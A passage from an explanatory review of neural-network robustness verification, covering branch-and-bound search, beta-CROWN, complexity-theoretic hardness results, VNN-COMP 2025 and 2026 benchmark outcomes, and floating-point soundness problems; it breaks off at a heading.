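| x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x | 0.5 | Closed |

When x + y ≤ 0, the bound is 0.5 whether x − y is positive or negative, so the search can cover all four patterns by closing three cases. The saving can be much larger in a bigger network. If 100 neurons are unstable and the search closes a case after ten splits, that case can cover up to 2⁹⁰ patterns.

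A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of one input. Bunel and colleagues got their best results this way on the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. But halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For inputs this large, splitting ReLUs is far more efficient, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

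### Bounding many cases on a GPU

Every new case needs a bound, so the speed of the bounding method matters as well as its tightness. Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case. A linear program can easily include the condition x + y ≥ 0, but solving one is slow and hard to run in parallel. CROWN's backward substitution runs well on a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound many cases at once, but the substitution takes its minimum over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that the split has ruled out.

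*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by adding a penalty for each split. In a case where x + y ≥ 0, the method subtracts β(x + y) from the margin, with β ≥ 0. This never raises the margin of inputs in the case, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on their margin. The penalty raises the margin of inputs outside the case, which keeps them from lowering the bound. In a case where x + y ≤ 0, the method adds β(x + y) instead. The verifier then adjusts β in small steps to raise the bound, and can stop at any point because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

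The penalties can also reveal patterns that no input can produce. Suppose the example had a third ReLU with input x − 0.5. This ReLU is on only if x is at least 0.5, but the other two can both be off only if x is at most 0. With suitable penalties for these three settings, the total added to the margin is

β(x + y) + β(x − y) − 2β(x − 0.5) = β

The verifier can increase β indefinitely, so the lower bound grows without limit. This proves the case is empty, so the verifier closes it. CROWN alone cannot detect such cases, so a complete verifier built on it still needed slow linear programs.

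The faster bounds allow a much larger search. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit for each. A verifier based on linear programs examined an average of about 1,000 cases per property and ran out of time on 36% of them. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases and ran out of time on 6%.

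A search that stops early is still useful, because the lowest bound among its remaining cases holds for the whole perturbation set. On a small MNIST network, CROWN without splits certified 15.8% of images, and PRIMA, a strong multi-neuron relaxation, certified 59.8%. Although β-CROWN uses a simpler relaxation than PRIMA in each case, splitting neurons let it certify 72.7%, close to the upper limit of 73.2% set by PGD attacks.

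β-CROWN became the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it combines branch and bound with cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can pass its tightened neuron ranges to a mixed-integer solver.

### What determines the size of the search

The search can finish a case when the error in its bound is smaller than the lowest margin in that case. The search therefore grows with the number of unstable neurons, which cause the error, and shrinks as the margin increases. The table shows results from Tjeng and colleagues for five MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

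| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Cases explored (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | On linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 1.9 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 750 |
| Large convolutional | On linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 8.2 |
| Two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 87 |
| One layer of 500 | On a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 4,641 |

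The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of the size of the search. The large convolutional network has about 100 times as many ReLUs as the network with one layer of 500, but its search was far smaller. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, yet adversarial training produced more than four times as many unstable neurons as training on linear bounds. The true average for the last network is higher than 4,641, because the solver ran out of time on 16% of the images.

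Even the number of unstable neurons does not fully predict how many cases the verifier must examine. The network with two layers of 200 had the fewest unstable neurons, but the verifier examined more cases for it than for the large convolutional network. The number of cases also depends on how many rival classes the verifier can rule out in advance by showing that their scores can never be the highest. It ruled out an average of 6.9 classes for the large convolutional network, 4.8 for the network with two layers of 200, and none for the network with one layer of 500.

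The number of cases per image also varies widely around these averages. For the network with two layers of 200, at least 90% of images needed no more than one case, while the hardest needed 103,481.

A larger radius widens every neuron's range, so more neurons are unstable and their relaxations are looser. In the two-ReLU example, if x and y lie between −r and r, the triangle bound is 2.5 − 3r and the true minimum is 2.5 − 2r. Below r = 0.83, the triangle bound is positive and the verifier needs no splits. Between 0.83 and 1.25, the network is still robust, but the proof requires three cases. Above 1.25, adversarial examples exist.

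Real networks can show a similar threshold. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network trained to be robust at a radius of 0.1 and found that the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once the radius exceeded 0.102. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and over four hours at 0.1.

Margins near zero make the search harder because they leave little room for error. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin on small networks and found that properties were easy to prove or disprove when the margin was far from zero, and much harder when it was close. Almost all the solvers they tried showed a similar trend, which suggests the difficulty lies in the problem itself, though they tested only 27 networks.

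The amount of work also depends on which neuron the verifier splits. Suppose the example's margin also subtracted 0.01 times a third ReLU with an input range of −2 to 2. Relaxing this ReLU adds an error of at most 0.01, so splitting it first would barely improve the bound. The verifier would then have to repeat the useful splits in both halves, closing six cases instead of three. Each further wasted split could double the work again.

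Finding the best split exactly would take too long, so verifiers estimate it. Bunel and colleagues' rule, BaBSR, uses one backward pass through the network to estimate how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes a few of the best candidates and calculates fast bounds for each. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it reduced β-CROWN's average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000.

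BaBSR's estimates can be misleading because the rule treats neurons as independent. If their inputs are highly correlated, fixing one neuron also changes the ranges of the others. BaBSR was among the worst ReLU-splitting methods on networks that Bunel and colleagues built with such correlations. Researchers are still looking for better rules, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that the scalability of verification depends on them.

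### Finding an attack and proving there is none

A verifier has to close every case to prove robustness, but it can stop as soon as it finds one adversarial example. If the constant in the two-ReLU example were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the point x = 1, y = 1 would have a margin of −0.5, and testing that point would disprove robustness without computing any bounds.

In Katz and colleagues' tests on another input, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within a radius of 0.05, but 609 seconds to prove that none existed within the smaller radius of 0.025.

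A verifier can first search the cases most likely to contain an adversarial example. Bunel and colleagues' method always picks the open case with the lowest bound. If the network is not robust, this may lead quickly to an adversarial example. If it is robust, the order makes little difference, because the verifier must close every case before it can certify the image. Any case left open could contain an adversarial example.

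## How hard is exact verification in the worst case?

Every known family of complete verifiers takes exponential time on some networks. A cleverer search is unlikely to avoid this, according to complexity theory, which studies how the time a problem requires grows with its size.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

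Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Verifying robustness within an ℓ∞ radius is a special case of this problem, in which a "yes" means that there is an adversarial example (or an exact tie).

Proving robustness means showing that no such input exists. This problem is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that are quick to check. An exact algorithm for deciding whether an adversarial example exists also decides whether the network is robust, so the two problems take the same time. An adversarial example is easy to check by running the network. But if every robust network had a proof of robustness that was short and quick to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So some robust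 networks probably have no short proof for a verifier to find, however well it searches.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original argument. Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate, but did not show that its numbers could be short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, since a linear program can check each pattern. This also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because an algorithm can try every pattern.

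The other gap was in the proof of hardness, which requires every input to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to enforce this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small constant. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so 0.5 also satisfies the condition. Sälzer and Lange fixed the construction and proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

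Verification also remains hard in the worst case when the perturbation set is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is coNP-hard to verify that the single output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network stays below a threshold. Their proof works for any input region, however small, that has some width in every direction.

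### Turning a logic problem into a network

The standard way to prove a problem NP-hard is a reduction, a fast translation to it from a problem already known to be NP-hard, in this case 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each clause has three literals, which are true/false variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

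Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction that is simple enough to check by hand. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A literal has the value x, or 1 − x if it is a negation. A clause whose literals have values p, q and r adds four ReLUs to the network and contributes this amount to the output:

(2/3)·[ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(q − 1/2) + ReLU(r − 1/2)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − 1/3)

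When every input is exactly 0 or 1, only the number of true literals matters:

| True literals in the clause | Added by the first three ReLUs | Subtracted by the last ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 however many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes nothing.

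An attacker can also choose values between 0 and 1, so the proof has to show that these never help. Let D be the sum of the three literals' distances from the nearest whole number. The clause's contribution then simplifies to

min((p + q + r)/3, 1/3) − D/3

This is never more than 1/3. If rounding the inputs would make the clause false, all three literals are at most 1/2, so D equals p + q + r and the contribution is at most 0. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 therefore never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is

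(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

For example, three variables can form eight different clauses that use each variable once. A formula that contains all eight is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Its network has 32 ReLUs and a maximum output of 7/3, while the network for a satisfiable formula with eight clauses would reach 8/3.

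To make this a robustness question, let the margin be (m − 1/2)/3 minus the output. Every value in the original input is 1/2, which gives a positive margin, and the attacker may change each value by up to 1/2. The lowest margin is −1/6 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/6 if it is not. A complete verifier that ran in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

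### Random noise on the weights

NP-hardness rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. But the hard networks might depend on exact weights, like the 2/3 and 1/3 above, and slight random changes to the weights might make these networks easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming can be very slow on contrived problems, but adding a little noise to the numbers makes it fast on average.

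Soltanalian proves that noise does not help in the same way here. In this model, an adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, before rounding. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every network after this noise and rounding, then NP would lie in BPP, the class of problems a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most one third. Researchers generally assume that NP does not lie in BPP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each hidden neuron, and weights between −1 and 1.

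The construction above is too sensitive to noise to prove this. The maximum may differ by only 1/3 between a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula, regardless of length, while the number of noisy weights grows with the formula. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values is m/60, or about 0.017m, from each.

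The noise can also shift the output by an amount that grows with m, but its expected effect is at most about 0.009m. The chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% at 64 clauses. An algorithm could decide a formula by building the network, adding the noise and running the supposed verifier with a time limit.

A numerical test illustrates why the gap has to grow. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of small eight-clause networks and found the noise level at which a simple bound could still guarantee the right answer half the time. That level stayed near 0.0011 when every copy had an unsatisfiable formula, but when only one did, it fell from about 0.0012 for a single network to 0.0000085 for 128 copies.

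These results don't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem still lets the adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and image classifiers aren't trained to encode 3-SAT formulas. Soltanalian notes that polynomial-time algorithms remain possible for networks with few unstable neurons, special architectures or large margins produced by training. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network trained on linear bounds, which needed about two linear programs per image, is consistent with this. A defender can also choose a network that is easy to verify, but NP-hardness rules out a guarantee of fast verification for arbitrary networks supplied by others.

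### Approximate answers

A verifier might not need to find the exact size r₀ of the smallest adversarial change to an input. If it certifies a radius r ≤ r₀, the ratio r₀/r measures how much robustness it fails to certify. A guaranteed upper bound on this ratio would be useful even if the bound were well above 1.

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on such guarantees for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since ln 10,000 is about 9.2, this roughly means that no such algorithm can guarantee a factor of nine for every network with 10,000 neurons, although the theorem describes growth and doesn't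 establish a definite limit at any single size. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

The theorem does not cover the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance, and real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. On small networks, the same paper's fast linear bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact radii from Reluplex and were over 10,000 times faster to compute.

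Estimating a network's largest output is also hard. In Soltanalian's construction, an estimate accurate to within 5% in either direction would distinguish m/3 from 0.3m, which is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the maximum to within any fixed multiplicative factor is hard, because such an estimate would have the right sign, and it is already hard to tell whether the maximum is positive.

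A verifier could instead try to use the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A small constant guarantees that small changes to the input can't move the output far. But Froese and colleagues show that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. They also show that for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative, an algorithm can compute the constant for the ℓ1 distance in polynomial time.

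### Few inputs or few layers

The 3-SAT reduction uses one input per variable, so the hard networks it produces have many inputs. Image classifiers also have many inputs, but the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have only five. An algorithm whose running time grew quickly only with the number of inputs could suit networks with so few.

There is a simple algorithm of this kind. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a straight line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, and the verifier can solve a linear program in each. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, Froese and colleagues give a running time of

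n^(hd) · poly(N)

where N is the length of the network's description in bits and poly(N) is some polynomial in N. This is polynomial if both d and h are fixed, but the exponent soon becomes impractical. The collision-avoidance networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the first factor is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

A better algorithm would take f(d)·N^c steps, where f can be any function and c is a constant that does not depend on d. The number of inputs, d, would then affect the running time only through the factor f(d). Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that verification is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even with a single hidden layer, so it probably has no such algorithm. W[1] is the parameterised counterpart of NP, and researchers widely believe that its hardest problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

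One of those problems is finding a clique, a group of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. In Froese and colleagues' version, every node has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one node of each. Their network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node. The network's score is the number of inputs that match a node of their colour plus the number of pairs of selected nodes joined by an edge.

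The reduction numbers the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, which lets the network recognise an edge from only two inputs. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for instance, a sum of 9 can only come from nodes 1 and 8. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike at each sum that corresponds to an edge. With four colours, the maximum score is 4 + 6 = 10 if the graph has the required clique, and at most 9 otherwise. Subtracting 9 therefore gives a network that can output a positive number only if the clique exists.

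Deeper networks are harder still in this classification. With h hidden layers the problem is W[h]-hard, and researchers believe that each level of this hierarchy is harder than the one before. If depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input, because successive layers can extract the digits of that one number and each digit can encode a separate choice. Limiting only the number of inputs or only the number of layers therefore does not make the problem easy.

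### The refuted hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial running times but not ones that grow only slightly faster. To prove stronger limits, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own proof shortly afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with n variables and m clauses as

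(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. But it shrinks slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.63 for a trillion, before multiplying by the constant hidden in the O notation. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof of the refutation in an 18-page paper.

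Some of the limits on verification depended on this hypothesis, while others need only weaker assumptions:

| Limit on verification | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time exact verifier | P ≠ NP | None |
| No guaranteed ℓ1 ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | None |
| No verifier with polynomial expected time on every noisy network | NP is not contained in BPP | None |
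| No f(d)·N^c algorithm for d inputs | W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable | Removes one argument for the assumption |
| No f(d)·N^o(d) algorithm for a fixed number of layers | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |
| No f(h)·N^o(h) algorithm for h hidden layers and a fixed number of inputs | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |
| No 2^o(n^c) algorithm for the same ℓ1 ratio, for some constant c between 0 and 1 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |

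The fourth row changes because the hypothesis would have implied that row's assumption. The assumption could still be true, and the W[1]-hardness proof does not use the hypothesis.

Froese and colleagues concluded from the fifth and sixth rows that enumerating regions is essentially optimal. Their argument relied on a limit for finding cliques, which Fortnow lists among the consequences of the hypothesis. He notes that these consequences may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. Enumeration may therefore still be optimal, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to prove it.

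The new 3-SAT algorithm does not automatically give a faster verifier. Fortnow notes that it does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating network verification would also add too many, since the translation would have to represent the arithmetic as well as the on/off choices. He adds that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a much faster 3-SAT algorithm, one running in 2^(n^o(1)) time, and that the new result is not close to this.

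Whether P equals NP remains an open question. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, reproduces an earlier note on why its author believed the two classes differ. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The author was more persuaded by the fact that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP. The only reason the note gave for believing that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, needs roughly quadratic time was that people had failed to find a faster algorithm. That belief turned out to be false in October 2026.

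## What does exact verification cost on real networks, and can its answers be trusted?

The hardness results do not establish how long a verifier takes on an ordinary trained network. The best measurements come from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the tools ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Each instance consisted of a network, a property to check and a time limit.

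*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The same tool had also won the year before.

The 94% depends heavily on the mix of instances. Nearly a third come from one benchmark whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes CROWN-style bounds without splitting any neurons, still settled 1,551 instances. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table shows α,β-CROWN's on seven of them.

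| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
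| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet resembles ImageNet but has 200. For the residual and transformer benchmarks, the designers removed pictures that a simple bound could already certify, so these rows understate how often verification succeeds on ordinary test pictures.

### From days to seconds

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Verifying a property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances for these networks under a 116-second time limit. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

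Faster hardware accounts for part of this, but the algorithms have also improved. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which prunes the input region. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it can cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half for networks used to prove that a controller is stable.

These networks also suit verifiers unusually well, because with only five inputs a tool can split the input region instead of the ReLUs.

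### Why a large network can be easy

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million trained parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but this doesn't mean that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel affects only a small patch of the first layer's outputs, so few neurons become unstable and the verifier has little to search.

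The running times suggest that the properties vary widely in difficulty. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on 15 of them, but between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on the other three. The time limit averaged 1,200 seconds, so these three proofs finished close to it. Vibecheck, the runner-up, proved one of the three, and no other tool proved any.

Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 of its instances.

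How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function, as well as on the function itself. A program called ReluSplitter can make verification harder by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable, while every output stays the same. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT settled only 94.

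### Vision transformers

A transformer processes a picture as a sequence of patches and uses an operation called attention to set how much each patch influences the others. The two transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, roughly 1,800 times fewer than VGG-16. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one. The radius was 1/255, one step of pixel value, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances within the limit of 100 seconds each.

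Attention is difficult to verify because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the picture. Suppose u and v each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest convex relaxation of their product allows a value of −1 at u = v = 0, where the true product is 0, so the error is 1. If the verifier splits the range of u at zero, the largest error in each half is 0.5. Splitting a product therefore only reduces the error, whereas splitting an unstable ReLU removes that neuron's error completely. As a result, a network with attention can't be divided into a finite list of on/off patterns that each make it linear.

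One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, in about a second each. This result calls for caution because no other tool proved more than 123, and the benchmark's designers had removed images for which a strong PGD attack found an adversarial example. A tool that wrongly answered "robust" every time might therefore lose no points, and the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

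Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) note in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the competition version of another verifier, Marabou, turned out to be unsound on the transformer benchmark. The optimisation program it relied on could report that no counterexample existed in cases where the researchers expected one. This doesn't show that ACT's answers are wrong, and ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network to catch errors. But until someone confirms its proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

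### Binarised networks

A binarised network restricts its weights, its neurons' outputs or both to −1 and +1, which saves memory and energy on small devices. The competition's three networks classify German road signs. The 45 instances test each network on three pictures at five radii from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 instances, and no tool proved any of the other nine robust. At most those nine could have been robust, so the results mainly show that these networks are fragile.

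Binarised networks are also hard to bound. If a neuron's input lies between −0.001 and 0.001, a ReLU outputs at most 0.001, but a binarised neuron may output either −1 or +1. A tiny uncertainty in one layer can therefore become a large one in the next.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six convolutional networks trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows how many runs reached the limit.

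| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Standard width | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs. At 1,000 seconds each, those runs alone took about 35 days of machine time without producing an answer.

Timeouts leave a network's true robustness uncertain. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the certified accuracy is 60.28%, but verification timed out on another 14.33% of the test set, so the true figure could be as high as 74.61%. The networks trained for the larger radius of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts, probably because that training leaves fewer neurons unstable.

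For the competition, Kaulen grouped the pictures by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on each. He drew ten for each network: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Timeouts were therefore 30% of the chosen pictures, up from 5% of the original runs. The average time limit was also shorter, at six minutes.

α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck 33, while the next best tool settled 20. These shares are much lower than they would be for pictures drawn at random. SuperSimple's attack found 11 adversarial examples, as many as either of the leading tools, but SuperSimple didn't prove a single instance. α,β-CROWN proved 27. The extra computation in the best verifiers thus went into proofs, and it found no adversarial examples beyond the number a simple attack could find.

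Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for certified training. A better training method has limited practical value if the guarantees it is supposed to provide take too long to verify.

### A verifier written largely by AI

Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly running Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a developer's plain-language instructions.

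The tool mostly combines known methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a fast branch-and-bound search on the GPU. α,β-CROWN, by contrast, builds on a series of papers that began in 2018. AI has evidently made building a competitive verifier much quicker, although the AI had that published research to draw on.

The hardest instances were still difficult to verify. Vibecheck proved 111 of the transformer instances, 12 fewer than the winner, and settled one more TinyImageNet instance. It received no penalties for wrong answers, which is reassuring for a large program written by AI but doesn't prove that the program is sound.

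### Language models

Before a verifier can search a large model, it has to fit its bounds into memory. CROWN's backward calculation may need a coefficient for every pair of neurons across two layers. With 100,000 neurons in each layer, that is ten billion coefficients, or 40 GB at four bytes each, which is more than the competition's GPUs can hold. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit, because standard implementations keep the weights and coefficients on one device. The paper adapts two techniques used to train large models to divide this data among several GPUs. That makes room for larger networks, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases an exact search has to resolve.

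Researchers have begun to compute bounds for language models in the GPT family, which predict the next word or word fragment. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The tests certify properties of attention in the first two of the model's twelve layers, using 480 attention queries per layer, drawn from five samples. A guarantee about the model's next word would need bounds through all the layers, and errors can grow at every step. In these tests, CROWN did better than interval bounds on small models but worse on GPT-2, so results for small transformers may not carry over to larger ones.

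Methods of this kind often use zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of a list of directions. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. For a nonlinear layer, the verifier substitutes a straight line and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to language models with CORA, a verifier that is sound but incomplete. Ladner and colleagues also list ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT to find a suitable way to represent sets of values in large GPT models.

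The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. The verifier checks only a small classifier that takes those 30 numbers as input. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, but each guarantee covers a range of values for each of the 30 numbers, and many combinations within those ranges may not correspond to any sentence.

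### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits. In this format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

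because the added 1 is too small to register. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. The order of operations can therefore change a network's output, and different chips or software libraries may use different orders.

Rounding can make a verifier wrong in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations may make its lower bound on the margin slightly too high. Even if the bound is correct, rounding in the deployed network may make its outputs differ from those of the mathematical function that the verifier analysed.

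Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point errors. For a pretrained network, they efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. They conclude that a reliable verifier must model every floating-point calculation, in both the network and the verifier, either accurately or conservatively.

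A conservative verifier could require the margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error rather than just zero. It would certify fewer pictures and would need a valid limit on the rounding error.

Some tools use interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so their bounds are guaranteed to contain the real-number result. Szász and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. In the example above, the real-number answer is 1, so an interval containing only 1 is correct, but the deployed program outputs 0. They call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds hold for the floating-point output in the environment where the network will run. That environment may vary between runs, for instance if a GPU adds numbers in a different order.

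To test this, they built networks that detect features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation, and verification already requires a lot.

These results matter most when someone else supplies the network. An honest developer has no reason to include a component that depends on rounding, and for most pictures the margin will be much larger than any rounding error. But Jia and Rinard's first attack didn't require a specially built network, so pictures with a margin close to zero are at risk even when the developer is honest.

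### Counting wrong answers

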